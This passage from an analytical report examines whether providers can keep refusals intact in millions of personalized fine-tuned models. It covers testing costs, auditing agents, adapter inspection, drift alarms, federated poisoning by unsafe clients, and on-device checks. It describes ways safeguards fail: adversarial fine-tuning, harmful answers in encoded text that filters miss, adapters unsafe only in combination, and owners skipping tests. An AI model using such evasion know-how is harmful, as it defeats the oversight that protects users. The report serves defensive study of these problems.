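| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

This is far more selective than the refusal loss in most fine-tuning experiments, and the model's general abilities barely changed. But authorizing chemistry also cut refusals in biology by 18 percentage points. When cybersecurity was authorized, the share of general harmful requests, on subjects such as violence and hate, that the model didn't refuse rose from 0.7% to 14.8%.

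Tan and colleagues do not say who should get permission or how to verify it. OpenAI already faces these questions in its special access programme for the life sciences, which offers a less restricted version of its services to customers who meet its criteria.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a hypernetwork that takes a list of written safety policies and generates an adapter to match. The organization that deploys the model can switch off a policy, such as the one on misinformation, and get a new adapter without further training. It might choose policies based on a user's age, location or preferences. No outside authority has to approve the choice, so safety depends on how careful the organization is.

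In Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, the method was better at making a model safer than at relaxing its restrictions. With every policy on, the share of safe replies from a model with 7 billion weights rose from 80.0% to 97.6%. In an earlier version of the method, switching off the policy relevant to each request still left 90.9% of replies safe, more than before this training. The researchers attribute the small effect of switching off policies in categories such as violence to refusals the original model had already learned. This is reassuring for the public, but a professional with a legitimate reason for an exception might still get a refusal.

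If providers openly granted exceptions, a novelist or vaccine researcher who could get one might have less reason to covertly train their model to refuse less. Exceptions won't satisfy people whose requests no provider would approve. A provider would also need to test each exception together with the user's adapter, since training on personal data could widen an exception that was safe by itself.

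## Can a provider check millions of personal models before they run?

A provider could probably afford to test a million personal models every week for large losses of refusals. It couldn't give each one the review that a company gives a single model before release. Proving that each one almost never fails would cost far more. The evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments with models trained on public or artificial data.

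### One review, repeated a million times

Before releasing a model, a company runs it on large sets of test requests and asks people to attack it (red-teaming). OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes two jailbreak tests, one built from published techniques and the other from prompts that human attackers wrote. For the first, OpenAI reports how safe the model is against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. Reviews like this still miss problems, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

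If one review takes ten people two weeks, reviewing a million models would take 20 million person-weeks. Models that change weekly would be out of date before their reviews were finished. Even a ten-minute check of each model every week would take about 4,200 full-time reviewers.

Providers already rely on automatic tests for the models that developers fine-tune. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories but also tells customers in its fine-tuning guide to run their own evaluations. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was its most advanced model for fine-tuning, describes a program that simulates conversations with the new model, as Microsoft also does for base models. Neither company states how many requests it uses or how often its test is wrong.

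Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". For personal models, the scores would be worth keeping too, because a model could pass every week while refusing slightly less each time, and the verdicts alone wouldn't show the decline.

### How many requests does each model need?

Suppose a model fulfils a share p of harmful requests, and the provider tests it on n requests chosen at random. The chance that it refuses all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

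p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model that refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench could therefore still have a harmful compliance rate of nearly 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. For a million models, that means three billion replies in every round of testing.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. Suppose each test uses 500 tokens, including the reply and a judge model's reading of it. Of the two illustrative prices below, the lower is for a small model and the higher is for a large one.

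| Price per million tokens | One round, a million models | Per user, per round | Per user, per year of weekly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $300,000 | $0.30 | $15.60 |
| $5 | $7.5 million | $7.50 | $390 |

A provider that charges $20 a month takes in $240 a year from each user. Full testing would use 6.5% of that at the lower price, and would cost more than the user pays at the higher price.

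Three thousand requests spread over OpenAI's 13 categories come to about 230 each, so a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3% in any one category. Ruling out rates above 0.1% in every category would take 39,000 requests per model. The results would also apply only to requests like those in the test, and a user may word things quite differently.

A provider that required every model to refuse 3,000 harmful requests in a row would reject nearly all personal models, including ones that refuse as often as they did before training. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused 99.78% of harmful requests in the figure cited earlier, and at that rate it would have about a 0.14% chance of passing.

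A provider needs much less testing to find personal models that are far worse than the base model at refusing harmful requests. Suppose the base model fulfils 2% of harmful requests. The provider could give each personal model 50 harmful requests and flag it if it fulfils five or more.

| Personal model's true harmful compliance rate | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 10% |
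| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% |

This short test needs a sixtieth as many replies as the long one and catches nearly every model whose refusals have collapsed, but it misses most small losses. It would also miss about half of the models that had lost all their refusals in one subject out of eleven and none in the others, because these models would fulfil only about one request in ten.

The measurements are also noisy. Fraser and colleagues got different results when they changed only the random seed. A personal model near the limit could therefore pass one week and fail the next, even if the new data didn't cause the change.

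### What does a random sample show?

The formula for requests also applies to models. If a provider tests 3,000 randomly chosen models and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all its models are faulty. Among a million models, up to about 1,000 could still be faulty, and the provider would not know which ones.

Sampling is better at catching common faults. If a badly chosen training setting ruined 1% of the models, a random sample of 300 would include at least one ruined model 95% of the time. Giving 3,000 models the long test requires nine million replies, 0.3% of the number needed to test every model.

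A random sample can easily miss a fault concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5,000 of the million users are nurses, locksmiths and crime novelists, whose harmless writing resembles the requests that a model learns to refuse. A sample of 3,000 would include only about 15 of them. If all 15 passed, as many as a fifth of the group's models could still be faulty. Sampling such groups separately would work better, but the provider would have to sort users by what they write about, which some of them won't like.

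### False alarms

A provider could instead screen every model with a test that takes little compute and examine only the models that fail. Suppose 0.1% of a million models are faulty, and the screen catches 99% of the faulty ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models (1,000) | 990 | 10 |
| Sound models (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about one in eleven flagged models is faulty, even though the screen is very accurate, because sound models outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1.

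How much this matters depends on what the provider does with flagged models. If it gives each one the long automatic test, it needs about 33 million more replies, roughly 1% of the number needed to give every model that test. If a person spends an hour on each, it needs about 275 full-time reviewers. If it blocks them, about 41% of users with a sound model would lose access to it at least once a year, assuming that each week's errors are independent.

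Real screens are much less accurate. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor. It could read the training data, question the audited model before and after fine-tuning, and run a test of 330 harmful requests, adapting them to anything suspicious in the data. It then gave the audited model a risk score from 0 to 10. They audited eight models they had trained using known attacks and five trained on harmless data, 20 times each.

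With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The fixed set of harmful requests alone caught only 19.4%, because several of the attacks require the user to word the request in a particular way. In the example above, the full auditor would catch 562 faulty models and miss 438, with the same 9,990 false alarms.

The 1% figure is uncertain because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Combining several audits seems to help. An auditor that could only read the data and question the models caught 5.6% of attacks without a false alarm, but a second auditor that reviewed ten such audits caught 49.4%. Running ten audits and reviewing them takes at least ten times as much work for each model.

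Some of the false alarms may also have been correct. Egler and colleagues counted a model trained on Alpaca as harmless because nobody intended harm, although such training can weaken refusals. The auditor sometimes detected real weakening in models from the harmless group and gave them high scores. A provider worried about refusal loss would want those flags. But Egler and colleagues say the auditor still has difficulty judging subtle, unintended losses, which are presumably the most common kind in personal models.

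### Scoring the training data

A provider could check the data before training on it. An ordinary content filter won't help much, because training on harmless text can also weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how each example would change the weights.

They first train one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another to prefer safe replies. The change in the first copy's weights gives a "danger" direction, and the change in the second gives a "safety" direction. They then work out how a single training step on an example would change each adapted matrix, and compare that change with the two directions:

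score = Σ uₘ · (Dₘ − Sₘ)

Here uₘ is the example's change to matrix m, Dₘ is the danger direction and Sₘ is the safety direction, with each scaled to length 1. An example scores high if training on it would push the weights towards danger and away from safety.

To test the scores, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked harmless examples by risk, picked five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate adapter on each group. The table shows how often the resulting models fulfilled harmful requests. In the last two rows, the scores came from a different model than the one being trained.

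| Scores from | Model trained | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Dolly data) | Same | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Dolly data) | Same | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

These are large differences between groups of harmless text. The harmful compliance rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of the 12 main comparisons, while the competing methods rarely put all five groups in the right order. A provider could save money by computing the scores on a small model, since those scores still ranked the data correctly for a model four times as large. But when scores from Qwen ranked the data for Llama, Llama still fulfilled 28% of harmful requests after training on the lowest-scoring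 group, so scores from another model can show which data is riskier but not that any of it is safe.

Scoring takes roughly as much computing as one or two extra passes through the data, so it might nearly double the computing needed to train an OPPU adapter, which makes only two or three passes. Deciding what counts as a bad score is harder. Wang and colleagues ranked examples against others from the same public dataset, but a provider would need a limit that means the same thing for every user. They also trained for ten passes, so a personal model trained for two or three might lose fewer refusals from the same text.

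It may be better for the provider to use the scores to choose which adapters get the long test than to delete high-scoring examples. Deleting them might protect refusals, but in a nurse's data they could be the notes about overdoses that she most wants her assistant to learn from.

### Reading the adapter's weights

An adapter is a small file that a program can examine quickly without generating any replies. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether the file alone can show that training has damaged a model.

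Paul made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ten came from training on replies that people had preferred, and served as the healthy examples. Eight came from training the model to prefer the more harmful of two replies, and six from training it to prefer the less helpful one. Most of the others were made instead by computing a direction from the model's activations and writing it straight into the adapter.

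For each adapted matrix, Paul broke the change BA into its separate patterns. The program recorded how strong the patterns were, how evenly the change was spread among them, and how closely their directions matched those in a typical healthy adapter. A simple statistical classifier then learned to distinguish healthy adapters from drifted ones. Its accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen drifted adapter a higher drift score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1.00 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

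Paul's classifier scored 1.00 on the 11 adapters held back for testing, but such a small test is weak evidence. The healthy adapters were also trained by imitation and the drifted ones by other methods, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the training method instead of the damage. A fairer comparison is between the adapters trained towards harm and those trained towards unhelpfulness, which used the same method and settings. The classifier separated those perfectly too, but with only about five adapters in the test.

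The classifier did much worse on a method that wasn't in its training data. After training on preference-trained adapters, it rated every directly written adapter as healthier than every preference-trained one, for an AUC of 0.00. The directly written adapters made the model produce gibberish, so this result may be weak evidence about other methods that do work. Paul still concludes that a provider would need to calibrate such a screen separately for each training method. That may be less of a problem for a service that trains every personal adapter the same way.

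The link with refusals is weaker. Adapters trained towards harm fulfilled 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Adapters trained towards unhelpfulness fulfilled only 15.3%, but the classifier rated them as drifted with equal confidence. Across the 24 healthy and preference-trained adapters, the rank correlation between drift score and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Paul says that most of this correlation reflects which side of the healthy boundary an adapter is on, not how badly it behaves.

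Every adapter in the experiment was either healthy or deliberately damaged. A personal adapter should differ from a typical healthy one because it carries its user's style, and Paul didn't test whether the classifier would mistake that difference for damage. An inexpensive experiment would be to train adapters on many people's writing, measure their refusals, and see whether the weights predict the loss of refusals.

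### Tracking drift from one update to the next

Weekly updates give the provider a history to compare against. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested a simple way of using it. They trained one rank-8 adapter on three tasks in sequence, with 500 examples of each: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task, they compared the model's predictions with the base model's on a fixed set of questions it never trained on.

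They measure drift with the KL divergence, averaged over the fixed questions:

drift = average of Σ p_now(w) × log(p_now(w) / p_base(w))

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and the two probabilities come from the current model and the base model. A drift of zero means their predictions are identical. The check takes very little compute because the program predicts only the first token of each reply and gets the base model's prediction by switching off the adapter.

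Each cell in the table gives the drift, followed by the model's average accuracy on all three tasks.

| Model | After central banks | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02, 52% | 3.68, 44% | 8.02, 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47, 52% | 0.37, 61% | 3.27, 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49, 54% | 0.66, 58% | 3.80, 49% |

Gemma's drift rose as its accuracy fell, as it should if drift is to serve as an alarm. But an alarm set at 3 would have gone off after Gemma's first update, when its accuracy was the highest of the three stages, and after Qwen's last update, which lowered Qwen's accuracy by only two points. Over all the tests, the correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.683, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in exact proportion to drift. When Paula and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the correlation for that order was only −0.286, which could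 easily be due to chance. They don't think the measure is ready to set limits for stopping or undoing an update.

A provider with a single base model could set one limit for that model, but differences between users would be harder to handle. Training on arithmetic caused the largest jump in all three models, presumably in part because the training answers were bare numbers, which changes how a reply begins. A user whose messages all start with "Yo" might also exceed the limit.

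Paula and colleagues used tasks from public datasets rather than personal data, and they didn't measure refusals. But their measure could suit refusals quite well, because safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of a reply. If the fixed set included a few hundred harmful requests, the provider could see whether the opening words of a refusal were becoming less likely before the model started to comply.

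Early warning could be valuable because refusals may fail suddenly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. While the weights moved most of the way towards the danger direction, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A personal model could go through several uneventful updates before a similar collapse, so passing a safety test last month would be weak evidence that it is safe this month. The researchers used the movement of the weights to explain the loss of safety, and didn't test whether it could provide early warning.

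### Testing the network that makes the adapters

If a hypernetwork generates the adapters, as in Profile-to-PEFT, the provider can test the generator before it has any users. It could write or collect 3,000 user profiles, generate an adapter from each and give every adapter the long test, which would take nine million replies. The results would stay relevant until the provider changes the generator or the base model, which is longer than the results for one person's adapter would.

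Instead of sampling profiles at random, the provider could also search for those that weaken refusals most, for instance by altering existing profiles. It could then train the generator to preserve refusals for them. Ordinary per-user training has no such shortcut because each adapter comes from its own training run.

A test that found no safety problems would cover only users who resemble the test profiles. Profile-to-PEFT's advantage in writing disappeared for users unlike those in its training data, and its safety could weaken for them too. The adapter can also change with the request, so the provider has to generate adapters for the harmful requests used in the test.

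Pathmanathan and Huang measured the safety of models with adapters from their generator, Compliance2LoRA. But the generator takes a list of safety policies as input, and such lists vary far less than the lives of a million users.

### Filtering the replies

A provider can filter replies without identifying which user's adapter produced them, so it can test one filter thoroughly and use it for everyone. In its safety guide, OpenAI describes a version for users whose activity suggests a possible violation. OpenAI can hold back a reply to one of these users while it runs more checks, and the user sees the reply only if it passes.

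A filter blocks only a proportion of harmful answers, so the model's own refusals still matter. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If a personal model, like its base model, fulfils 2% of harmful requests, users receive answers to 0.1% of those requests. If the personal model has lost most of its refusals and fulfils 60%, users receive answers to 3%, which is more than the base model would allow without a filter.

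The filter would also block some harmless replies. If a million people each receive 20 replies a day, that is 20 million replies, and a filter that wrongly stops one in a thousand would block 20,000 harmless ones every day. Nurses and crime novelists would probably have more replies blocked than most users.

The calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on every model, but the filter might do worse on a model that writes in someone's slang or private shorthand. In some of the attacks that Egler and colleagues examined, the model had learned to give harmful answers in encoded text, which ordinary content filters can't read. A filter on the provider's servers also doesn't check the output of a model that runs elsewhere.

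### Adapters in combination

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that pass safety tests separately can be unsafe together, though its adapters were built to have this effect. Testing every possible pair isn't practical, because a million adapters make about 500 billion pairs. But a provider only needs to test the combinations that people use. If each of a million users has one personal adapter and one shared adapter for their profession, there are a million combinations to test, one for each personal adapter.

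Combining adapters can also cause accidental damage. *Audit Before You Merge* reports that simply merging four public adapters lowered a Llama model's score by 10.5 points in school mathematics and 18.3 points in programming. These tests didn't measure refusals. The paper also reports that some public adapters were made for a different version of the base model and others changed almost nothing. Checking for both faults costs little, so a provider should do it before paying for a safety test.

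### Which kind of checking is impossible?

A provider can't practically have people review every model, but it could run full behavioural tests if 3,000 requests per model count as full. For small models, at the lower illustrative price, weekly testing would cost about $1.30 a month per user. But no finite test covers everything a person could ask, even when a company reviews only one model.

A provider could probably get a useful degree of assurance with a manageable amount of testing. Suppose that 1,000 of a million models now fulfil 20% of harmful requests and the rest still fulfil 2%. The provider gives every model the short test, then gives the long test to those that fail and to a random 3,000.

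| Step | Models tested | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Short test, 50 requests | 1,000,000 | 50 million |
| Long test for flagged models | about 4,200 | 12.6 million |
| Long test for a random sample | 3,000 | 9 million |

The total is about 72 million replies, or 2.4% of what the long test would need for everyone. At the illustrative prices above, a round would cost between $7,200 and $180,000, or at most 18 cents per user. The round would find about 980 of the 1,000 badly damaged models. The provider would also have to vary the requests from week to week and keep them out of the safety training, or the models could end up refusing the test requests but few other harmful ones.

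The provider also needs a safe response when an adapter fails the check. *On the Scaling of PEFT* notes that a provider can roll back an adapter, so a user whose new adapter fails could keep last week's while the provider repairs the new one, perhaps with a few dozen safety examples. False alarms would then be much easier to tolerate, because a wrongly flagged user would lose a week of updates instead of the whole assistant.

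With such a scheme, a provider could truthfully say that very few of its personal models have lost a large share of their refusals, but it couldn't promise that any particular user's model is as safe as the base model. A model whose harmful compliance rate had risen from 2% to 5% would pass the short test nine times out of ten, and one that misbehaved only in response to a secret phrase would probably pass every time.

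## What can a developer see when training happens on the user's device?

The company that supplied the model (the developer, from here on) can run these tests only if it has the adapters. If a phone trains its owner's adapter and never uploads it, the developer can't test the finished model on harmful requests. The developer's checks depend on which data and weights leave the phone.

| Arrangement | What leaves the phone | What the developer can test |
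|---|---|---|
| Training wholly on the device | Nothing | The base model and the training software |
| Federated training | Changes to the weights | The shared model, and sometimes each phone's changes |
| Federated training with a personal part | Changes to the shared part | The shared part without the personal part |

### Where the data and weights go

In the first arrangement, the phone downloads the base model, trains an adapter on the user's stored messages, and keeps the adapter on the phone. The developer knows how the training works but not what it produced, because that depends on the messages. The developer can test the same software on messages from invented users or volunteers, though volunteers may not be typical users. If the phone generates its adapter with a hypernetwork, as in Augenstein and colleagues' design, the developer can at least test the hypernetwork before releasing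 it.

In federated training, many devices train one model together without uploading their data. The server sends the current model to a sample of phones, and each phone trains it on its owner's text and sends back the result, often just an adapter. The server then averages the results:

new shared model = Σ pₖθₖ

Here θₖ is the set of weights from phone k, and pₖ is that phone's share of the training examples. If 1,000 phones contribute equally, each one accounts for 0.1% of the average. After many rounds, everyone gets the same model rather than a personal one, and the developer can review it as thoroughly as any other release.

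The third arrangement adds a private adapter on top of the shared one:

W′ = W + BₛAₛ + BᵤAᵤ

The phone trains both adapters but uploads only changes to the shared one, BₛAₛ, while the user's own adapter, BᵤAᵤ, stays on the phone. The developer can test the shared model, W + BₛAₛ, but can't tell from those tests whether adding BᵤAᵤ removes the model's refusals.

### What secure aggregation hides

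The changes that a phone uploads, called its update, depend on its owner's text and can reveal some of it. Tao, Tian and colleagues, whose defence for federated training appears below, list attacks that infer private information from updates as one of the risks. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server learn the sum of many updates without seeing any single one.

In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones' updates would change one weight by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9. The first and second phones share the number 5, the first and third share −3, and the second and third share 8.

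| Phone | True update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 + 5 − 3 = 2.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.1 − 5 + 8 = 3.1 |
| Third | −0.9 | −0.9 + 3 − 8 = −5.9 |
| Sum | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. It can't tell that the third phone caused the fall. (Real systems use much larger random numbers and wrap the results around like a clock, so that a masked update reveals nothing by its size.)

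If that fall weakened refusals, the developer could still find the damage by testing the combined model, and could discard the whole round. But it couldn't identify the phone responsible or exclude it next time. It could narrow the search by splitting the phones into groups of 100 and testing each group's sum separately, but each person would then be hidden among 99 others instead of many thousands. Smaller groups would make a harmful update easier to locate but would give each person less privacy.

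### Experiments with unsafe participants

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) describe *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* as the first work to show that participants with unsafe data can damage the safety of a language model trained through federated training. In their main experiment, ten participants held 500 examples each. Seven had ordinary conversations, and three had harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers trained a Llama-2 model with adapters for 100 rounds, then used a judge model to count how many of its replies to AdvBench's harmful requests were safe.

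Tao, Tian and colleagues later ran similar experiments on a newer Llama model in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026). The table gives the share of safe replies with the best version of each group's defence.

| Experiment | No unsafe clients | 30% unsafe clients | 30% unsafe, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 10 clients | 66% | 26% | 84% |
| Ye and colleagues, 50 clients | 56% | 11% | 81% |
| Ye and colleagues, 100 clients | 55% | 9% | 82% |
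| Tao and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat data | 76% | 15% | 77% |
| Tao and colleagues, WildChat data | 54% | 8% | 55% |

Even when only 20% of clients were unsafe, the share of safe replies in Tao and colleagues' LMSYS-Chat experiment fell from 76% to 21%.

Ye and colleagues first tried six standard defences, most of which ignore or give less weight to updates that differ from the rest. None raised the share of safe replies by as much as six percentage points, and one, Krum, completely excluded two of the harmless clients. They argue that the updates look alike because harmless and harmful examples both teach the model to give a direct, detailed answer without refusing. This fits the earlier evidence that training on harmless text can also weaken refusals.

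In the paper's own defence, the server trains the combined adapter on 1,000 more examples after the last round, some of them harmful requests with safe answers. The server doesn't need to see individual updates for this, so the defence works just as well with secure aggregation. It can't repair a private adapter that never reaches the server, although the phone could run a similar repair itself.

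Tao and colleagues instead try to detect the unsafe clients. Before federated training starts, they train a simple classifier on updates they have labelled as harmless or malicious. For a new update, it calculates

s = σ(a · x + c)

where x lists the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, a and c are numbers the classifier has learned, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The server gives suspicious updates less weight in the average.

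This doesn't necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues, who couldn't tell the two kinds of update apart by comparing whole updates with one another. Tao and colleagues' classifier learned from labelled examples, so it could easily have found a pattern too faint to affect overall similarity. The harmless examples were ordinary chats, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would treat an update from a nurse's notes, which could weaken refusals without being malicious.

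A more basic limitation is that the classifier needs access to each update separately, so secure aggregation would make it useless on the server. Its success is also a good argument for secure aggregation. If a simple formula can detect from an update that someone trained on harmful conversations, a similar one might detect an illness or a religion.

The classifier also becomes less reliable in later rounds, because updates change as the shared model learns. Tao and colleagues therefore stop revising clients' scores after the early rounds in two of the three versions. The third version keeps scoring clients by having each one train a second adapter just for detection, so it depends on the client doing this honestly.

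Another approach puts safety examples on the devices. In the federated experiment in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client had 500 examples from Alpaca, 15 of them (3%) for safety training. The trained model got a safety score of 95. The developer can send every phone the same safety examples, so this method needs no access to anyone's messages. In the same experiment, malicious clients could make the shared model refuse requests on a topic of their choice, so a bad update can cause over-refusal as well as harmful compliance. When 20% of clients were malicious, safety and helpfulness both tended to fall.

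None of these results measures how much a personal model would lose. Ye and colleagues started from a version of Llama-2 without safety training, so a third of its replies were unsafe even with no unsafe clients. Their experiment mostly shows that bad data can stop a model from learning to refuse. The share of unsafe clients was also very high, since 20% of a million users would be 200,000 people. Neither group reports a test with 1% or less.

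### What Apple and Google allow

Apple used to let app developers train adapters for its on-device language model. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) presents this as a feature of a new programming framework. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers trained the adapter on a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or on a Linux machine with a GPU, then distributed it to their app's users. Each adapter was about 160 megabytes, roughly 19 times the size of an OPPU adapter. Developers needed Apple's permission to deploy one, and Apple told them to evaluate each adapter's safety themselves.

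These adapters taught the model an app's task from a dataset that the app's developer had prepared, so all the app's users could share one adapter. Apple stopped supporting adapters with version 27 of its operating systems, as a reply in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on its developer forum confirms. The last version of the training toolkit doesn't work with version 27.

In its 2026 description of its third generation of models, Apple says that it doesn't train them on people's private data or interactions. This statement is about the models that Apple builds for everyone, so it doesn't rule out training an adapter on a user's phone, but Apple doesn't mention such a feature in the description.

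Google trains the adapters for Gemini Nano, its language model for Android phones. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) explains that Google tests the model on features such as summarizing and proofreading, and trains an adapter for a feature if the results show that it needs one. Everyone who uses the feature gets the same adapter. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) adds that Google includes safety data suited to the app when it trains these adapters.

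The next version, Gemini Nano 4, is due on high-end phones later in 2026, according to *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O* (Shi, 2026). It also mentions LiteRT-LM, a separate tool that lets app developers run their own fine-tuned small models on Android. A developer could therefore supply a model with weaker refusals, deliberately or by accident. Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, which *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes as an open model, so anyone could retrain away Gemma 4's refusals on their own computer.

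None of these documents describes a feature that trains a language model's adapter on one user's data, whether on the phone or through federated training. Either company could be doing this without mentioning it, but based on the public evidence, the risk on phones is still in the future.

#### Filters outside the adapter

Both companies check requests and replies with filters separate from the adapter. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano, manages its adapters, and applies safety checks before and after the model replies. Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation says that AICore keeps no record of requests or replies and has no direct access to the internet. This protects users, but it also means Google gets no logs from AICore showing which harmful replies its filters missed.

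Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that Apple's filters, called guardrails, can block a harmful reply even if a request was worded to get past the check on requests. However, Apple lists guardrails as a separate setting that an app chooses when it loads the model for a particular use. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the person who wrote Apple's safety guide says that turning them off is sometimes appropriate and that the model may refuse anyway. When guardrails are off, the model's own refusals are the remaining safeguard, and a personal adapter could weaken them.

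### Which remedies work without inspection?

The most useful remedy is probably for the phone to test each new adapter before using it. It could first check whether the model still begins its replies to a standard set of harmful requests with a refusal. Chang and colleagues report that a Pixel 10 Pro can read 940 tokens a second, so reading 300 requests of 50 tokens each would take about 16 seconds. Generating full replies to 50 requests would take longer, but the phone could do this overnight and check the replies with its output filter. This test would miss any harmful replies that the filter misses.

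If the adapter failed, the phone could keep the previous one without reporting the failure. It could also send the developer a 1 for a failure or a 0 for a pass through secure aggregation, so the developer would learn how many phones failed but not which ones. With the short test described earlier, about 3,000 of a million models would fail by chance even if none had changed. A total of 10,000 failures would show that something had gone wrong, perhaps with the training software, which the developer could then fix for everyone.

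These checks only work if the phone runs them properly. An owner who wants fewer refusals could try to skip the test or load a different adapter afterwards. The phone could prevent this by rejecting any adapter without a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This works well when the developer trains and tests the adapter itself, but if training happens on the phone, the developer would be signing a file it has never seen. The phone could instead sign the adapter with a key in its security chip, but only after the adapter has passed the test.

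Hardware attestation can make that signature more trustworthy. The phone's security chip signs a statement about which software the phone is running, and the developer or another program checks it. This can show that the phone ran the approved training and testing software, but not that the adapter is safe, because training on harmless text can weaken refusals even with approved software. Requiring attestation would also lock out people who modify their phones for good reasons, such as keeping an old one working.

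Output filters don't depend on how the adapter was trained, so they are the best safeguard against a failure that the test missed. But a phone's owner can interfere with a filter on the phone more easily than with one on a server, and the developer has fewer chances to notice.

The phone can easily enforce a limit on the adapter's rank by checking it before loading the adapter. This would probably help somewhat with accidental losses, but even a tiny adapter can remove refusals, so it makes more sense to restrict what the adapter can change, as SaLoRA does. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA on a small Llama model. After training on harmless data, the refusal rate rose from 82% to 99% with SaLoRA and to 95% with an ordinary adapter. Since refusals rose even without SaLoRA, this test shows little about whether it can prevent an accidental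 loss. When 5% of the training data was openly harmful, the Llama model with SaLoRA still complied with 84% of harmful requests and a Qwen model with SaLoRA complied with 88%, compared with 94% to 96% for ordinary adapters.

### Privacy and smaller models

There is a strong case for keeping personal adapters hidden from the developer. A year of a user's messages includes details of other people's illnesses, debts and quarrels, and those people never agreed to let a company examine them. An adapter trained on the messages may reveal some of these details. If a company collects millions of adapters to check whether the models still refuse harmful requests, a thief or a government could obtain them too. That would harm people who had done nothing wrong, and most of their adapters would probably have passed the check.

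Checking an adapter doesn't always require a person to see the data. Apple runs its larger models on a system called Private Cloud Compute, which it says never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. In principle, a similar system could train an adapter, test it on thousands of harmful requests, return it to the phone and delete everything except the test results. Apple describes Private Cloud Compute as a way to run models and doesn't propose this use. People would also have to trust such a system with their messages, and some will reasonably refuse.

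Models on phones may also be less able to cause serious harm. In the 2025 talk, Apple's engineers warn that their model of about 3 billion weights has limited knowledge of the world, and they advise against using it for arithmetic, programming or facts it hasn't been shown to get right. When they asked it about bagels, it described a plain bagel as having lots of toppings. A model like that would give poor instructions for making a weapon, even if it never refused.

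A small phone model that has lost its refusals could still write a threatening message or encourage someone to hurt themselves, because neither takes much knowledge. Its wrong answers can also be dangerous, for example about how much of a medicine is safe to take. Phone models are also growing. The larger of Apple's two new on-device models has 20 billion weights, though it uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A developer therefore can't assume that next year's model will be as harmless without refusals as a smaller one.

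## What do laws and company safety rules require when a user's data changes a model?

The EU, California and New York all have rules for modified AI models, but none clearly requires a provider to retest refusals each time one person's data changes a model. The rules depend on how people use a system, how much computing went into it, or whether a change is "substantial". A personal adapter can weaken refusals without meeting any of these conditions. Some companies test fine-tuned models, though usually less thoroughly than the models they release.

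### Systems that keep learning

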